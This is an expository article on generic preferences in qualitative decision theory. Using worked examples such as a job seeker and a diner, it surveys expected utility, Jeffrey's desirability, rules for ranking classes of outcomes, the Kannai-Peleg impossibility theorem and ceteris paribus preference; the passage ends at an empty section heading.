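# Preferences over classes of outcomes in qualitative decision theory

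## Expected utility and the statements people make about what they want

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. In the standard version, expected utility theory, the agent starts with complete descriptions of the possible outcomes and should choose the act whose outcomes are best on average. People rarely describe their wishes in that much detail. Someone who would rather eat Italian than Chinese tonight is comparing two kinds of evening, each of which could go in many different ways. In a 1999 survey, Jon Doyle, a computer scientist, and Richmond Thomason, who worked across philosophy, linguistics and computer science, called such statements generic preferences and gave them a central place in qualitative decision theory. This field seeks ways to represent and make decisions with few or no numbers, and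 to combine these methods with numerical ones.

### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a fact outside the agent's control, such as the weather, that affects what an act leads to. An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out. The agent's preference order ranks outcomes by the relation "at least as good as".

Theorists usually assume that an agent's preference order is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, the agent considers at least one to be as good as the other. Transitivity means that if the agent considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it also considers A at least as good as C. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences would pay a little to trade C for A, then accept B for A and C for B, and end up where it began with less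 money. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A reasonable person may have no view about which is better. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules.

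A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. A probability function measures how likely each outcome is if the agent performs a given act. The expected utility of an act *a* is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6.

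| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 to her instead of 5, 0 and 10. She ranks them exactly as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it.

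So a ranking of outcomes does not always settle a choice under uncertainty. We also need to know how much better one outcome is than another for the person choosing, and the usual way to find out is to offer gambles. With the first set of numbers, the walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and tossing a fair coin between a soaking and a dry walk with free hands. With the second set, she minds the umbrella more, and is indifferent between carrying it and a gamble that gives her a one-in-three chance of the dry, free-handed walk and otherwise a soaking.

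Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that probabilities and utilities can be derived from preferences. If an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique except for its zero point and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. But Savage had to assume preferences over a very large set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in every state of the world. Critics objected that some of these acts seem impossible, such as one that brings total bliss to everyone even in the state where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

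### The price of complete outcomes

Outcomes must be complete because the theory assigns each one a single utility, which makes sense only if the outcome cannot come about in two ways that differ in value. A shopper choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend, for example, cannot treat "I drink lemonade" as an outcome, because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is closer, but its value may still depend on whether a friend who loves lemonade comes round. The analyst has to keep splitting outcomes until no remaining detail would change their value. Doyle and Thomason described the outcomes of the standard theory as unrefinable for this reason. A finer description is always possible, but it would make no difference to the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022),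 most contemporary authors count any fact about the decision-maker's situation that matters to her as part of a consequence, which technically means describing the whole world she finds herself in. In practice they leave out whatever the decision will not alter.

Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features matter to someone choosing a place to live, such as whether it has a garden or is near a station. These give 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, possible outcomes, and each further feature doubles the number. No one could rank them one by one. Even an efficient sorting method may need more than 19 million pairwise comparisons, which would take over seven months at one per second, day and night.

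The count of a million applies to preferences with no pattern, but real preferences nearly always have some. If the features do not interact, so that each adds a fixed amount to the value of a home, twenty numbers can replace the million. Decision analysts have built utility functions on this principle since the 1970s under the name of multiattribute utility theory. Somebody still has to supply the twenty numbers, though, and people usually volunteer a description of the pattern in words instead.

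### Preferences between classes

A statement such as "the home has a garden" is true in some outcomes and false in others. The outcomes in which it is true form a class, which logicians call a proposition. With twenty independent yes-or-no features, the class of homes with a garden contains 524,288 outcomes, and so does the class of homes without one. A generic preference compares two such classes, so one sentence can convey a great deal of information. Doyle and Thomason considered this a main reason to include generic preferences in a formal theory. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, had already argued that general patterns of preference call for a language that refers directly to classes of outcomes.

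Besides the choice of restaurant, the 1999 survey describes an investor who prefers companies that respect the environment and a person who wants to retire young enough to enjoy it. Neither statement specifies a single outcome. The investor has not said what return she expects or how much of it she would give up. The other person has not named a retirement age, and which ages count as "young enough to enjoy it" depends on health. A financial adviser could still use either statement to rule out some portfolios and ask better questions about the rest.

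A preference order ranks individual outcomes, not classes of outcomes. A person who says she prefers Italian to Chinese food tonight could still, without contradicting herself, choose an excellent Chinese dinner over an Italian one that would give her food poisoning. Her statement therefore cannot mean that she prefers every Italian dinner to every Chinese one. It must relate the two classes in some weaker way, and the preference order alone does not determine which.

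One established form of expected utility theory does rank classes. Richard Jeffrey, whose theory dates from 1965, took propositions as the things an agent believes and desires, and treated acts as propositions that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition *p* is an average over the different ways *p*₁, *p*₂, … in which it could be true:

Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*) × P(*pᵢ* | *p*).

Suppose the diner thinks an Italian meal tonight has a 0.8 probability of being at a good trattoria, worth 10 to her, and a 0.2 probability of being at a tourist trap, worth 0. Italian then has a desirability of 8. If every Chinese meal is worth 7 to her, she prefers Italian. The ways *pᵢ* need not be complete outcomes, so Jeffrey's agent avoids the endless splitting.

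Now she hears that the trattoria is probably closed. The 0.8 drops to 0.3, the desirability of Italian falls to 3, and Chinese now ranks higher. This is sensible advice for tonight but a less convincing account of what "I'd rather eat Italian" means, because the odds have changed and her taste in food has not. Jeffrey read the desirability of a proposition as its news value, or how pleased the agent would be to learn that it is true, which depends on what else the agent expects. His ranking also needs probabilities and desirabilities as inputs, and a person who has offered only the general statement has supplied neither.

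### What Doyle and Thomason found missing

Doyle and Thomason wrote for researchers who wanted machines to make decisions or advise people about them. They listed the places where the traditional theory gives these researchers little help, and generic preferences were one item on the list.

Expected utility theory does not cover circumstances that nobody foresaw. The calculation begins once the acts and outcomes have been specified, and the theory does not explain how to specify them. A human analyst does this by asking questions and revising the answers, but a robot spacecraft, or a cleaning robot under a child's bed, has to do it for itself. People face the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who moves to a strange town has no preferences yet among its shops, and preferences among the shops back home do not apply. "I want a good life" is too vague to help. A generic preference for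 shops that save driving over shops that save money would at least narrow the choice.

The theory also offers little guidance on how preferences should change. Doyle and Thomason found it remarkable that so few researchers had studied the rational revision of preferences when so many had studied the revision of beliefs. They suspected that this was due to an old view in economics that preferences change slowly, and a wider conviction that desires, unlike beliefs, have no rational basis. In their main example, a client tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60, then gives up the idea after an hour's talk.

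They also pointed out that many people are uncomfortable with numerical trade-offs and that some are plainly inconsistent. A traveller who wants a cheaper trip but thinks the roads are too dangerous at this time of year treats the danger as a separate consideration. She does not value each journey as a lottery, although Savage's method requires roughly that kind of comparison. People may also have to explain their decisions to others. An expected utility of 5 against 4 is a poor explanation for a patient or the heirs to an estate, who want reasons they can recognise and dispute.

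A defender of the standard theory can fairly answer some of these objections by saying that expected utility is a criterion for a good decision, and a criterion can be correct even if people find it hard to apply or talk about. Doyle and Thomason largely accepted this point, writing that some of the failures lie in the quantitative representations and methods, not in the underlying theory. The reply works well for people's discomfort with numbers. It is weaker for unforeseen circumstances and changing preferences, because in those cases the agent does not yet have the fixed set of outcomes, or the fixed ranking of them, that the criterion requires.

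So they set out to extend decision theory while keeping what already worked. They did not expect purely qualitative information to settle the trade-offs in most practical decisions. They proposed, as one way to combine the two, using generic preferences to constrain the choice of a utility function and then using that function for the calculations. If the results looked wrong, the analyst would correct the general statements and compute a new function from them. They acknowledged that a large gap remained between these ideas and workable applications, and that no single approach dominated. They thought the foundations might take as much effort as those of the quantitative theory had.

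### Goals that a plan can only meet or miss

Artificial intelligence already had a simpler way to tell a machine what to do, which was to give it a goal. A goal is a target condition, such as "the monkey has the bananas", and a planning program searches for a sequence of actions that makes it true. The idea came from the economist Herbert Simon, who objected in the 1950s that the new decision theory required more information, memory and reasoning power than anyone has. He proposed that real agents look for an option that is good enough to reach a certain level of aspiration. AI researchers generalised this idea into goals, and planning programs have relied on them ever since.

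A target condition divides the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not. This makes goals easy to use, since the program can test a state and stop as soon as the condition holds, but it discards nearly all the information in the preference order. Wellman and Doyle (1991) pointed out two consequences in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*. If several plans are certain to achieve the goal, the condition gives no reason to choose one over another. If no plan can achieve it, a plan that nearly succeeds ranks no higher than one that ends in disaster. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman similarly objected that absolute goal conditions cannot express degrees of satisfaction or a preference for one goal over another.

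If every success has a utility of 1 and every failure 0, the expected utility of a plan is its probability of success. A planner can then prefer a plan that works nine times in ten to one that works six times in ten. Wellman and Doyle mentioned chess as a case where this is a useful approximation, though even there it leaves out draws and the importance of one game within a match. In other cases it can rank plans badly. For example, a plan with a 91 per cent chance of bananas and a broken leg for the monkey would rank above a safe plan with a 90 per cent chance of bananas.

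The monkey comes from an earlier paper on planning, and Wellman and Doyle used it to show why the two-way split misrepresents what the animal wants. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without. A planner that considers only bananas will often choose badly, and an analyst who treats the goal as all of the monkey's preferences will find nothing wrong with the choice.

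## Ranking classes by comparing their members

A preference order ranks single outcomes, so a theory of generic preferences also needs a way to compare classes of outcomes. A lifting rule derives these comparisons from comparisons of the classes' members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes several such rules, which differ mainly in whether they place a condition on every member of a class or only on some.

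A small example is enough to test them. A job seeker cares only about pay and hours. Pay is either high or low, and hours are either short or long, which makes four outcomes. From best to worst, she ranks them as follows:

1. high pay, short hours
2. high pay, long hours
3. low pay, short hours
4. low pay, long hours

She also says that, in general, she prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours. Both remarks seem true, so a satisfactory rule should count them as true and still allow her to prefer high pay with long hours to low pay with short hours.

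### Every member against every member

The most demanding rule ranks one class at least as high as another when every outcome in the first is at least as good as every outcome in the second. Suppose a job seeker is comparing four jobs that combine high or low pay with short or long hours, and she prefers high pay and short hours but cares more about pay. The rule supports her preference for high pay, because she ranks both well-paid jobs above both badly paid ones. It doesn't support her preference for short hours, because she would take the well-paid job with long hours over the badly paid job with short hours.

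If both remarks are true in this sense, the remark about pay requires high pay with long hours to be at least as good as low pay with short hours, and the remark about hours requires the reverse. The two jobs must then tie, so she cannot go on to say that she prefers one. Doyle and Wellman rejected the rule because they wanted people to be able to add such details one statement at a time.

The problem gets worse with more goals. Doyle and colleagues proved a general result in 1991 under the name "No tradeoffs". It concerns an agent with two or more goals, each of which this rule ranks at least as high as its complement. The goals must be independent, in the sense that for any two of them, some outcome meets the one and misses the other. It follows that:

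- any outcome that meets every goal is at least as good as any outcome that misses one;
- any outcome that meets at least one goal is at least as good as any outcome that misses them all;
- all outcomes that meet some goals and miss others are equally good.

All of this follows from the fact that any outcome *m* that meets at least one goal, *g*, is at least as good as any outcome *n* that misses at least one goal, *h*. If *g* and *h* are the same goal, this follows directly from the rule. If they are different, then by independence some outcome *x* meets *h* and misses *g*. Since *m* meets *g* and *x* misses it, *m* is at least as good as *x*. Since *x* meets *h* and *n* misses it, *x* is at least as good as *n*. By transitivity, *m* is at least as good as *n*. Any two partial successes therefore tie, because each meets some goal and misses some goal, which makes each at least as good as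 the other.

An agent with ten independent goals can meet or miss them in 1,024 combinations, and 1,022 of these are partial successes. Under this rule, an outcome that meets nine goals is no better than one that meets a single goal. Differences outside the goals can't make one partial success better than another either. If the job seeker also minds commuting, a well-paid job with long hours and a ten-minute journey must tie with the same job with a two-hour journey. If "prefers" means every member of one class is strictly better than every member of the other, her two remarks contradict each other.

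Allowing gaps in the preference order helps only a little. The encyclopedia lists a version of the rule that requires only that no outcome in the second class is better than any outcome in the first. The job seeker may then have no view about the two middle jobs instead of being indifferent between them, but she still cannot express a preference for either one, as she wanted to.

The demanding rule is appropriate for testing whether an improvement is guaranteed. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Endriss, 2011) describes a voter who knows that one vote will produce a tie among one set of candidates and another vote a tie among a different set, but knows nothing about how the tie-break works. She can be sure of preferring the first set exactly when all its members are at least as good as all members of the second. Someone who says she likes short hours, however, is not guaranteeing that every job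 with short hours will suit her.

### Best cases and worst cases

A weaker rule ranks class *p* at least as high as class *q* when, for each outcome in *q*, some outcome in *p* is at least as good. If the preference order is complete and the classes are finite, this amounts to comparing the best outcome in *p* with the best in *q*. This rule makes both of the job seeker's remarks true, because the best job with high pay is better than the best job with low pay, and the best job with short hours is better than the best job with long hours. She can still rank the two middle jobs as she likes.

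Comparing best cases makes sense when the agent will choose from the class herself. A diner who can pick any restaurant in town loses nothing if some of the Italian ones are terrible. But the rule can give bad results when someone else chooses or the outcome is left to chance. Suppose that one commission job in a hundred offers high pay and short hours and the other ninety-nine offer low pay and long hours, while every salaried job offers high pay and long hours. The rule favours commission jobs because their best case is better, but a job seeker who must take whatever an agency sends her would probably do better with a salaried job.

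The opposite approach is to compare worst cases. Class *p* ranks at least as high as *q* when each outcome in *p* is at least as good as some outcome in *q*. Both of her remarks hold again under this rule, but this time salaried work ranks above commission work. The rule suits someone who has no control over which outcome she gets and could not cope with a bad one, such as a parent who would lose the house on low pay. But a single bad member can lower the ranking of a whole class. If ninety-nine private-sector jobs in a hundred offered high pay and short hours and one offered low pay and long hours, the rule would rank the private sector below a public sector in which every job offered low pay and short hours.

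A combined rule, known as the Egli-Milner order, ranks one class at least as high as another only if its best case and its worst case are both at least as good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shi and Sun (2021) developed a logic for this rule. The job seeker's remarks satisfy it too, but commission jobs and salaried jobs become incomparable, because one class has the better best case and the other has the better worst case. That may be reasonable given so little information, but the rule can also give a clearly wrong ranking. Suppose two towns each have one ideal job and one dreadful one. The other ninety-eight jobs in each town have long hours, but they pay well in one town and badly in the other. The rule ranks the towns as equally good places to look for work.

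At the other extreme from the every-member rule, a rule could require only that some outcome in one class be at least as good as some outcome in the other. This rule is too weak to be of much use, because it would count both "I prefer short hours" and "I prefer long hours" as true of the same person. That person would prefer some job with short hours to some job with long hours, but would also prefer a high-paying job with long hours to a low-paying job with short hours.

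### The Kannai-Peleg theorem

Each of these rules has an obvious defect, and there is a limit to how much better a rule that uses only the preference order can be. *A note on the extension of an order on a set* (Kannai and Peleg, 1984) states two conditions that a sensible ranking of sets should satisfy, and proves that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies both when there are six or more objects.

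Whether the conditions are sensible depends on what a set stands for. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, distinguish three readings. The agent may receive one member without controlling which, she may pick a member, or she may receive all the members. If she prefers apples to pears, on the first reading she should prefer a guaranteed apple to "an apple or a pear". If she can pick, she may be indifferent, since she will take the apple anyway. If she gets everything in the set, she may well prefer the set with both fruits to the apple alone.

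Kannai and Peleg assumed that the agent gets one member of the class and does not control which. They had in mind tied elections, where a tie-breaking rule picks the winner. This assumption also fits many generic preferences, since a person who accepts "a job with short hours" will get one such job and may not know which. It fits less well when she can inspect the jobs and choose among them.

Write *A* > *B* when set *A* is strictly better than set *B*, and *A* ≥ *B* when it is at least as good. The two conditions are:

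- **The Gärdenfors principle.** Adding an object that is better than everything in a set makes the set strictly better. Adding an object that is worse than everything in it makes the set strictly worse.
- **Monotonicity**, which later authors call independence. If *A* > *B*, and *x* belongs to neither set, then adding *x* to both does not reverse the preference: *A* with *x* ≥ *B* with *x*.

Three levels of pay and two lengths of working week give six kinds of job. Suppose the job seeker ranks them strictly from 1, the best, to 6, the worst. The proof begins with a lemma that any set ties with the set containing only its best and worst members. For {1, 2, 3}, the Gärdenfors principle gives {2, 3} > {3}, and adding job 1 to both sides gives {1, 2, 3} ≥ {1, 3}. The same principle gives {1} > {1, 2}, and adding job 3 to both sides gives {1, 3} ≥ {1, 2, 3}. So {1, 2, 3} ties with {1, 3}. Repeating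 these steps proves the lemma for larger sets.

The rest of the proof compares {2, 5}, a gamble between a good job and a poor one, with {3}, a fairly good job for certain.

1. Suppose that {3} > {2, 5}. Adding job 6 to both gives {3, 6} ≥ {2, 5, 6}.
2. By the lemma, we can fill in the jobs between the best and worst of each set, so {3, 4, 5, 6} ≥ {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But the larger set is the smaller one plus a better job, so the Gärdenfors principle makes it strictly better. The supposition was false.
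3. Since the ranking is complete, {2, 5} ≥ {3}. Job 3 is better than job 4, so {2, 5} > {4}.
4. Adding job 1 to both gives {1, 2, 5} ≥ {1, 4}. Filling in the gaps again gives {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} ≥ {1, 2, 3, 4}. But here the larger set is the smaller one plus a worse job, so it should be strictly worse.

Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so no such ranking exists. The same is true with more than six objects, because the argument applies to any six of them.

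Each of the earlier rules fails at least one of the theorem's assumptions. Comparing only best cases violates the Gärdenfors principle, because adding a terrible job to a set leaves its best case unchanged. Comparing only worst cases violates it too, because adding an excellent job leaves the worst case unchanged. Requiring both a better best case and a better worst case satisfies the two conditions, as Kannai and Peleg pointed out, but gives up completeness. It does not rank {2, 5} against {3}, and step 3 of the proof needs that comparison.

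If the monotonicity condition is strengthened so that a strict preference must stay strict after the addition, the contradiction needs only three objects. Maly (2021) recounts this result, by Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik and also from 1984, in *Ranking Sets of Objects*. The two halves of the lemma would give both {1, 2, 3} > {1, 3} and {1, 3} > {1, 2, 3}.

But people who state generic preferences do not usually rank every possible class. Six outcomes form 63 non-empty sets, and the job seeker has compared only a few. Maly points out that the conflict does not arise for some families of sets, including those in which no two sets overlap. Italian dinners and Chinese dinners do not overlap, for example, but well-paid jobs and jobs with short hours do. Maly also shows that deciding whether the conflict arises for a given family is computationally hard in general, even when the family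 is written out in full.

The clash between these two conditions is one of many. Geist and Endriss searched about a million combinations of twenty published principles, using a program that tests whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. With up to eight objects, they found 84 minimal combinations that no ranking could satisfy. An earlier paper had claimed that one of these combinations was consistent. Kannai and Peleg took their own result as a sign that there is no general-purpose way to extend an order to sets, though they stressed that many particular problems have satisfactory solutions.

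### Averages weighted by probability

Someone who already accepts expected utility theory may wonder why any of this is necessary, since Jeffrey's averages already rank classes. In the terms of his book *The Logic of Decision*, the desirability of short hours to the job seeker is

Des(short) = P(high pay | short) × U(high pay, short) + P(low pay | short) × U(low pay, short),

and the formula for long hours has the same form.

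This average uses information that the earlier rules ignore. If each job is equally likely, a class with one ideal job and ninety-nine dreadful ones gets a low value, while a class with ninety-nine ideal jobs and one dreadful one gets a high value. Jeffrey's method also agrees with the every-member rule wherever that rule applies. If every outcome in one class is at least as good as every outcome in another, the first class's average is at least as high, whatever the probabilities.

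Ranking sets by their average value avoids the Kannai-Peleg theorem because it violates monotonicity. Suppose one set contains a single job worth 6, another contains two jobs worth 10 and 1, and every job in a set is equally likely. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the single job is better. Adding a job worth 0 to both sets lowers the averages to 3 and about 3.7, which reverses the preference because the new job is a larger share of the smaller set. This reversal is not irrational, which suggests that monotonicity is plausible only for someone who has no idea how likely the members are.

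Jeffrey's method can also compare any two classes that have some chance of being true. But the ranking can flip when only the odds change, as with the diner and the trattoria. Suppose the four jobs, from best to worst, have utilities of 10, 6, 4 and 0. The table applies the method to two labour markets.

| | Chance of high pay if hours are short | Chance of high pay if hours are long | Des(short) | Des(long) |
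|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay unrelated to hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| High pay mostly goes with long hours | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

She prefers short hours in the first market and long hours in the second, although her utilities are the same in both. In the second market, learning that a job has long hours is good news because the job probably pays well.

As in the umbrella example, the order of the outcomes does not determine which class ranks higher, even when the probabilities are known. Suppose the chance of high pay is 0.3 with short hours and 0.6 with long hours. With the utilities above, short hours have the higher expected utility, 5.8 to 3.6. If the utilities are 10, 9, 1 and 0 instead, she ranks the four jobs as before, but long hours are better, 5.4 to 3.7. The method therefore needs each outcome's utility and its probability given the class.

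A defender of Jeffrey can reply that odds should matter. If the job seeker must accept an unknown job and can specify only its hours, she should ask for long hours in the second market. Doyle and colleagues accepted that ordinary desires can depend on judgements of probability, and thought that probabilistic information, where available, could strengthen their own rules of inference. They also held that some situations call for reasoning about desires separately from beliefs.

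The job seeker's remark about hours seems to belong to one of those situations. Suppose she takes a job, and her employer later asks whether she would like to work longer for the same pay. It no longer matters that long hours usually go with high pay. Jeffrey's theory gives the right answer if we describe the option as "longer hours at my present pay", but the description has to mention the pay. At high pay, short hours are worth 10 to her and long hours 6. At low pay, short hours are worth 4 and long hours 0. She prefers short hours at either level of pay, and she can say so without knowing anything about the labour market.

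## Comparing classes with other things held equal

The job seeker's remark about short hours makes sense as a comparison between jobs that differ in hours but match in everything else that matters to her. Philosophers call this a preference *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2009) describes telling his wife, as they discussed which table to buy for their living room, that a round one was better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table is better than every square one.

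Doyle and Wellman turned this idea into a lifting rule. Under their definition, an agent prefers class *p* to class *q*, at least weakly, when the following is true of every pair of outcomes *x* and *y*:

> If *x* is in *p* but not in *q*, *y* is in *q* but not in *p*, and *x* and *y* match in all other relevant respects, then *x* is at least as good as *y*.

The preference is strict when the same condition does not hold in the other direction. If the agent's ranking of outcomes is complete, this means *x* is strictly better than *y* in at least one matching pair.

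Both of the job seeker's remarks pass this test. To check her preference for short hours, we compare job 1 (high pay, short hours) with job 2 (high pay, long hours), and job 3 (low pay, short hours) with job 4 (low pay, long hours). To check her preference for high pay, we compare job 1 with job 3, and job 2 with job 4. She prefers the lower-numbered job in each pair. Neither remark requires comparing jobs 2 and 3, so she can also say she prefers job 2 to job 3. The every-member rule did not allow this.

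The difference grows with the number of features. If homes are described by twenty yes-or-no features, the every-member rule tests a preference for a garden on nearly 275 billion pairs of homes, while the ceteris paribus rule tests it on the 524,288 pairs that differ only in the garden.

The rule allows indifference in some circumstances, but no reversals. Someone can strictly prefer having a garden and still not care about having one if the home is next to a park. But if she would rather have no garden in even one combination of circumstances, the general statement that she prefers a garden is false.

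### Outcomes that belong to both classes

The definition ignores outcomes that belong to both *p* and *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrates the issue with someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat, but could have both. If the definition counted homes with both animals, her preference would require a dog alone to be at least as good as a dog and a cat. A dog lover who would most like one of each could then not say that she prefers dogs to cats. Doyle and Wellman gave a more general reason. If both outcomes include a dog, comparing them only shows whether adding a cat is better, not whether dogs are better than cats.

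Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher, had reached the same view in his 1963 book *The Logic of Preference*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he asked what a preference for *p* over *q* amounts to in each of four starting positions. For the dog lover, these are:

- If she has both animals, she would rather lose the cat than the dog.
- If she has only a dog, she would rather keep it than exchange it for a cat.
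- If she has only a cat, she would rather exchange it for a dog than keep it.
- If she has neither, she would rather get a dog than a cat.

In all four cases she ends up with either a dog and no cat or a cat and no dog, and she prefers the dog.

Some logicians dispute this step. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) mentions a long critique by Jennings, who concluded that the step is a principle about choice, not preference. Von Wright's four cases do all look like choices, but this is hardly a defect for someone who wants to know how a general preference should guide decisions.

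A more practical drawback is that there is nothing to compare under the rule when one class contains the other. No one can have a labrador without having a dog, so "I prefer a labrador to a dog" is trivially true in the weak sense, and so is the reverse. To say something informative, the speaker has to compare labradors with other dogs.

### What it takes for two outcomes to match

The difficult phrase in the definition is "match in all other relevant respects". Von Wright tried to capture it using only the sentences that express the preference. In his formal language, letters stand for states of affairs, and a principle called amplification applies to any state of affairs *r* that the comparison does not mention:

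*p* > *q* if and only if (*p* and *r*) > (*q* and *r*), and (*p* and not-*r*) > (*q* and not-*r*).

Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella. By amplification, she prefers a raincoat with boots to an umbrella with boots, and a raincoat without boots to an umbrella without boots. She may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without boots, because those outcomes also differ in footwear.

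Von Wright used amplification and four other principles to test whether one statement of preference follows from others. Suppose the job seeker prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours. Amplification implies that short hours are better when pay is high, so job 1 (high pay, short hours) is better than job 2 (high pay, long hours). It also implies that high pay is better when hours are long, so job 2 is better than job 4 (low pay, long hours). By transitivity, job 1 is better than job 4.

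The weakness of this approach is that it depends on wording. "She has a raincoat" is true in exactly the same outcomes as "she has a raincoat and boots, or a raincoat and no boots", but the longer sentence mentions boots, so amplification no longer keeps boots constant. The principle also breaks the ordinary logical rule that we can replace a letter with any sentence. If we replace *r* with "she has a raincoat", one of the options becomes both having a raincoat and not having one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Wright's other principles appear in many later systems, but amplification does not, because it cannot be combined with substitution. Doyle and Wellman thought that von Wright had not noticed the difficulty and that, as a result, his logic could support only the simplest inferences.

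Wellman and Doyle avoided the problem in 1991 by starting from outcomes instead of sentences. They defined a framing as a set of attributes that gives every outcome its own description. In mathematical terms, it is a one-to-one function from the set of outcomes into the set of all combinations of attribute values. To define a goal *g*, they treated "*g* is true" as one attribute and wrote *b* for the values of all the others. Then *g* is a goal under the framing when

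(*g*, *b*) is at least as good as (not-*g*, *b*), for every *b* for which both outcomes exist.

A framing makes the "other things" explicit and allows attributes with more than two values, such as cost or commuting time. It need not include every combination of values, since some may be impossible. Wellman and Doyle called a framing exact if it includes every combination.

This definition covered only goals, which compare a class with its complement. In a second paper from the same year, Doyle and colleagues extended it to any two classes that a logical language can describe, which also removed the dependence on wording. In their system, each outcome makes each of a set of basic yes-or-no sentences, called atoms, true or false. The *support* of a sentence is the smallest set of atoms that determines whether it is true. Two outcomes match if they agree on every atom outside the support of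 the sentences being compared. Boots do not affect the truth of the longer sentence about the raincoat, so they are not in its support and stay constant for both versions. The drawbacks are that every feature must be expressible as a set of yes-or-no sentences and that someone has to choose the atoms.

By 1994, Doyle and Wellman no longer started from attributes or atoms. They assumed instead that each comparison comes with its own relation of matching, which they called a contextual equivalence. An outcome must match itself, matching must work in both directions, and if *x* matches *y* and *y* matches *z*, then *x* must match *z*. This relation sorts outcomes into groups, and the rule compares only outcomes in the same group. The groups can change with the comparison. Someone could group tables by wood and price to compare round ones with square ones, then by shape and price to compare oak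 with pine. Framings are a special case, in which outcomes with the same *b* form a group. Doyle and Wellman also wanted to cover comparisons that have nothing to do with preference, such as "Danes are taller than Sicilians".

This version is the most general, but it doesn't specify which outcomes should match. It also fits awkwardly with Hansson's remark about his table, which allowed for insignificant differences. A pound is an insignificant difference in the price of a table, but if tables a pound apart always match, a chain of small steps makes the cheapest table match the most expensive one. We could sort tables into price bands, but then two tables a pound apart might fall into different bands and not match. An alternative that both 1991 papers mention might suit the table better. It relies on how close outcomes are to each other, as in theories of counterfactual statements.

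### Smaller alternatives and an explicit list of conditions

All of these definitions compare complete outcomes, which philosophers often call possible worlds. People choosing furniture can't consider a whole world. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson replaced possible worlds with "contextually complete" alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these alternatives should cover every aspect under consideration, but not every aspect that someone might have considered. For the living room, "round, oak, 75 cm high, £300" may be enough.

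Hansson also separated the choice of which alternatives to compare from the comparison. In his general format, a function takes two classes, *p* and *q*, and returns a set of pairs of alternatives. The agent weakly prefers *p* to *q* if the first alternative in every pair is at least as good as the second. This gives the every-member rule if the function returns every pair with one member from *p* and one from *q*, and a ceteris paribus preference if it returns only matching pairs.

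The "other things" can also change unnoticed during an argument. To prevent this, van Benthem and colleagues' logic gives each statement about what is better a set of sentences, Γ, whose truth values must stay constant. Two outcomes match if the same sentences in Γ are true in both. One such statement is "some outcome that matches this one on Γ, and is at least as good, makes *p* true".

With this notation, van Benthem and colleagues could check which of von Wright's principles hold. Amplification is a theorem. Transitivity holds if Γ stays the same throughout and the middle term is possible. But von Wright kept constant whatever a comparison did not mention, so what is kept constant changes from one comparison to the next. Comparing a raincoat with an umbrella keeps boots constant, while comparing an umbrella with boots keeps the raincoat constant. They gave a small model in which someone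 prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r* in this sense, but does not prefer *p* to *r*.

Their logic can also express ideas from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. If Γ contains the other players' strategies, this means that no outcome that agrees with the present one on Γ is strictly better for her.

Ceteris paribus can mean "all other things being equal" or "all other things being normal". Someone who prefers red wine to white except with fish may prefer red in the normality sense. She does not prefer it in the equality sense if the food is among the things held constant, because she prefers white when both meals are fish.

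According to the July 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers now use classes of equivalent worlds to interpret "all else being equal". Van Benthem and colleagues found a complete set of axioms for their logic when Γ is finite, meaning that every valid principle has a proof. Seligman and Girard (2011) extended this to part of the infinite case, but nobody has found axioms for arbitrary infinite sets. This gap matters in theory because ordinary speakers never list their "other things", and the list might be infinite. It matters less if Hansson was right that people deliberate about small alternatives, since these involve only a few considerations.

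### How a new description can create a goal

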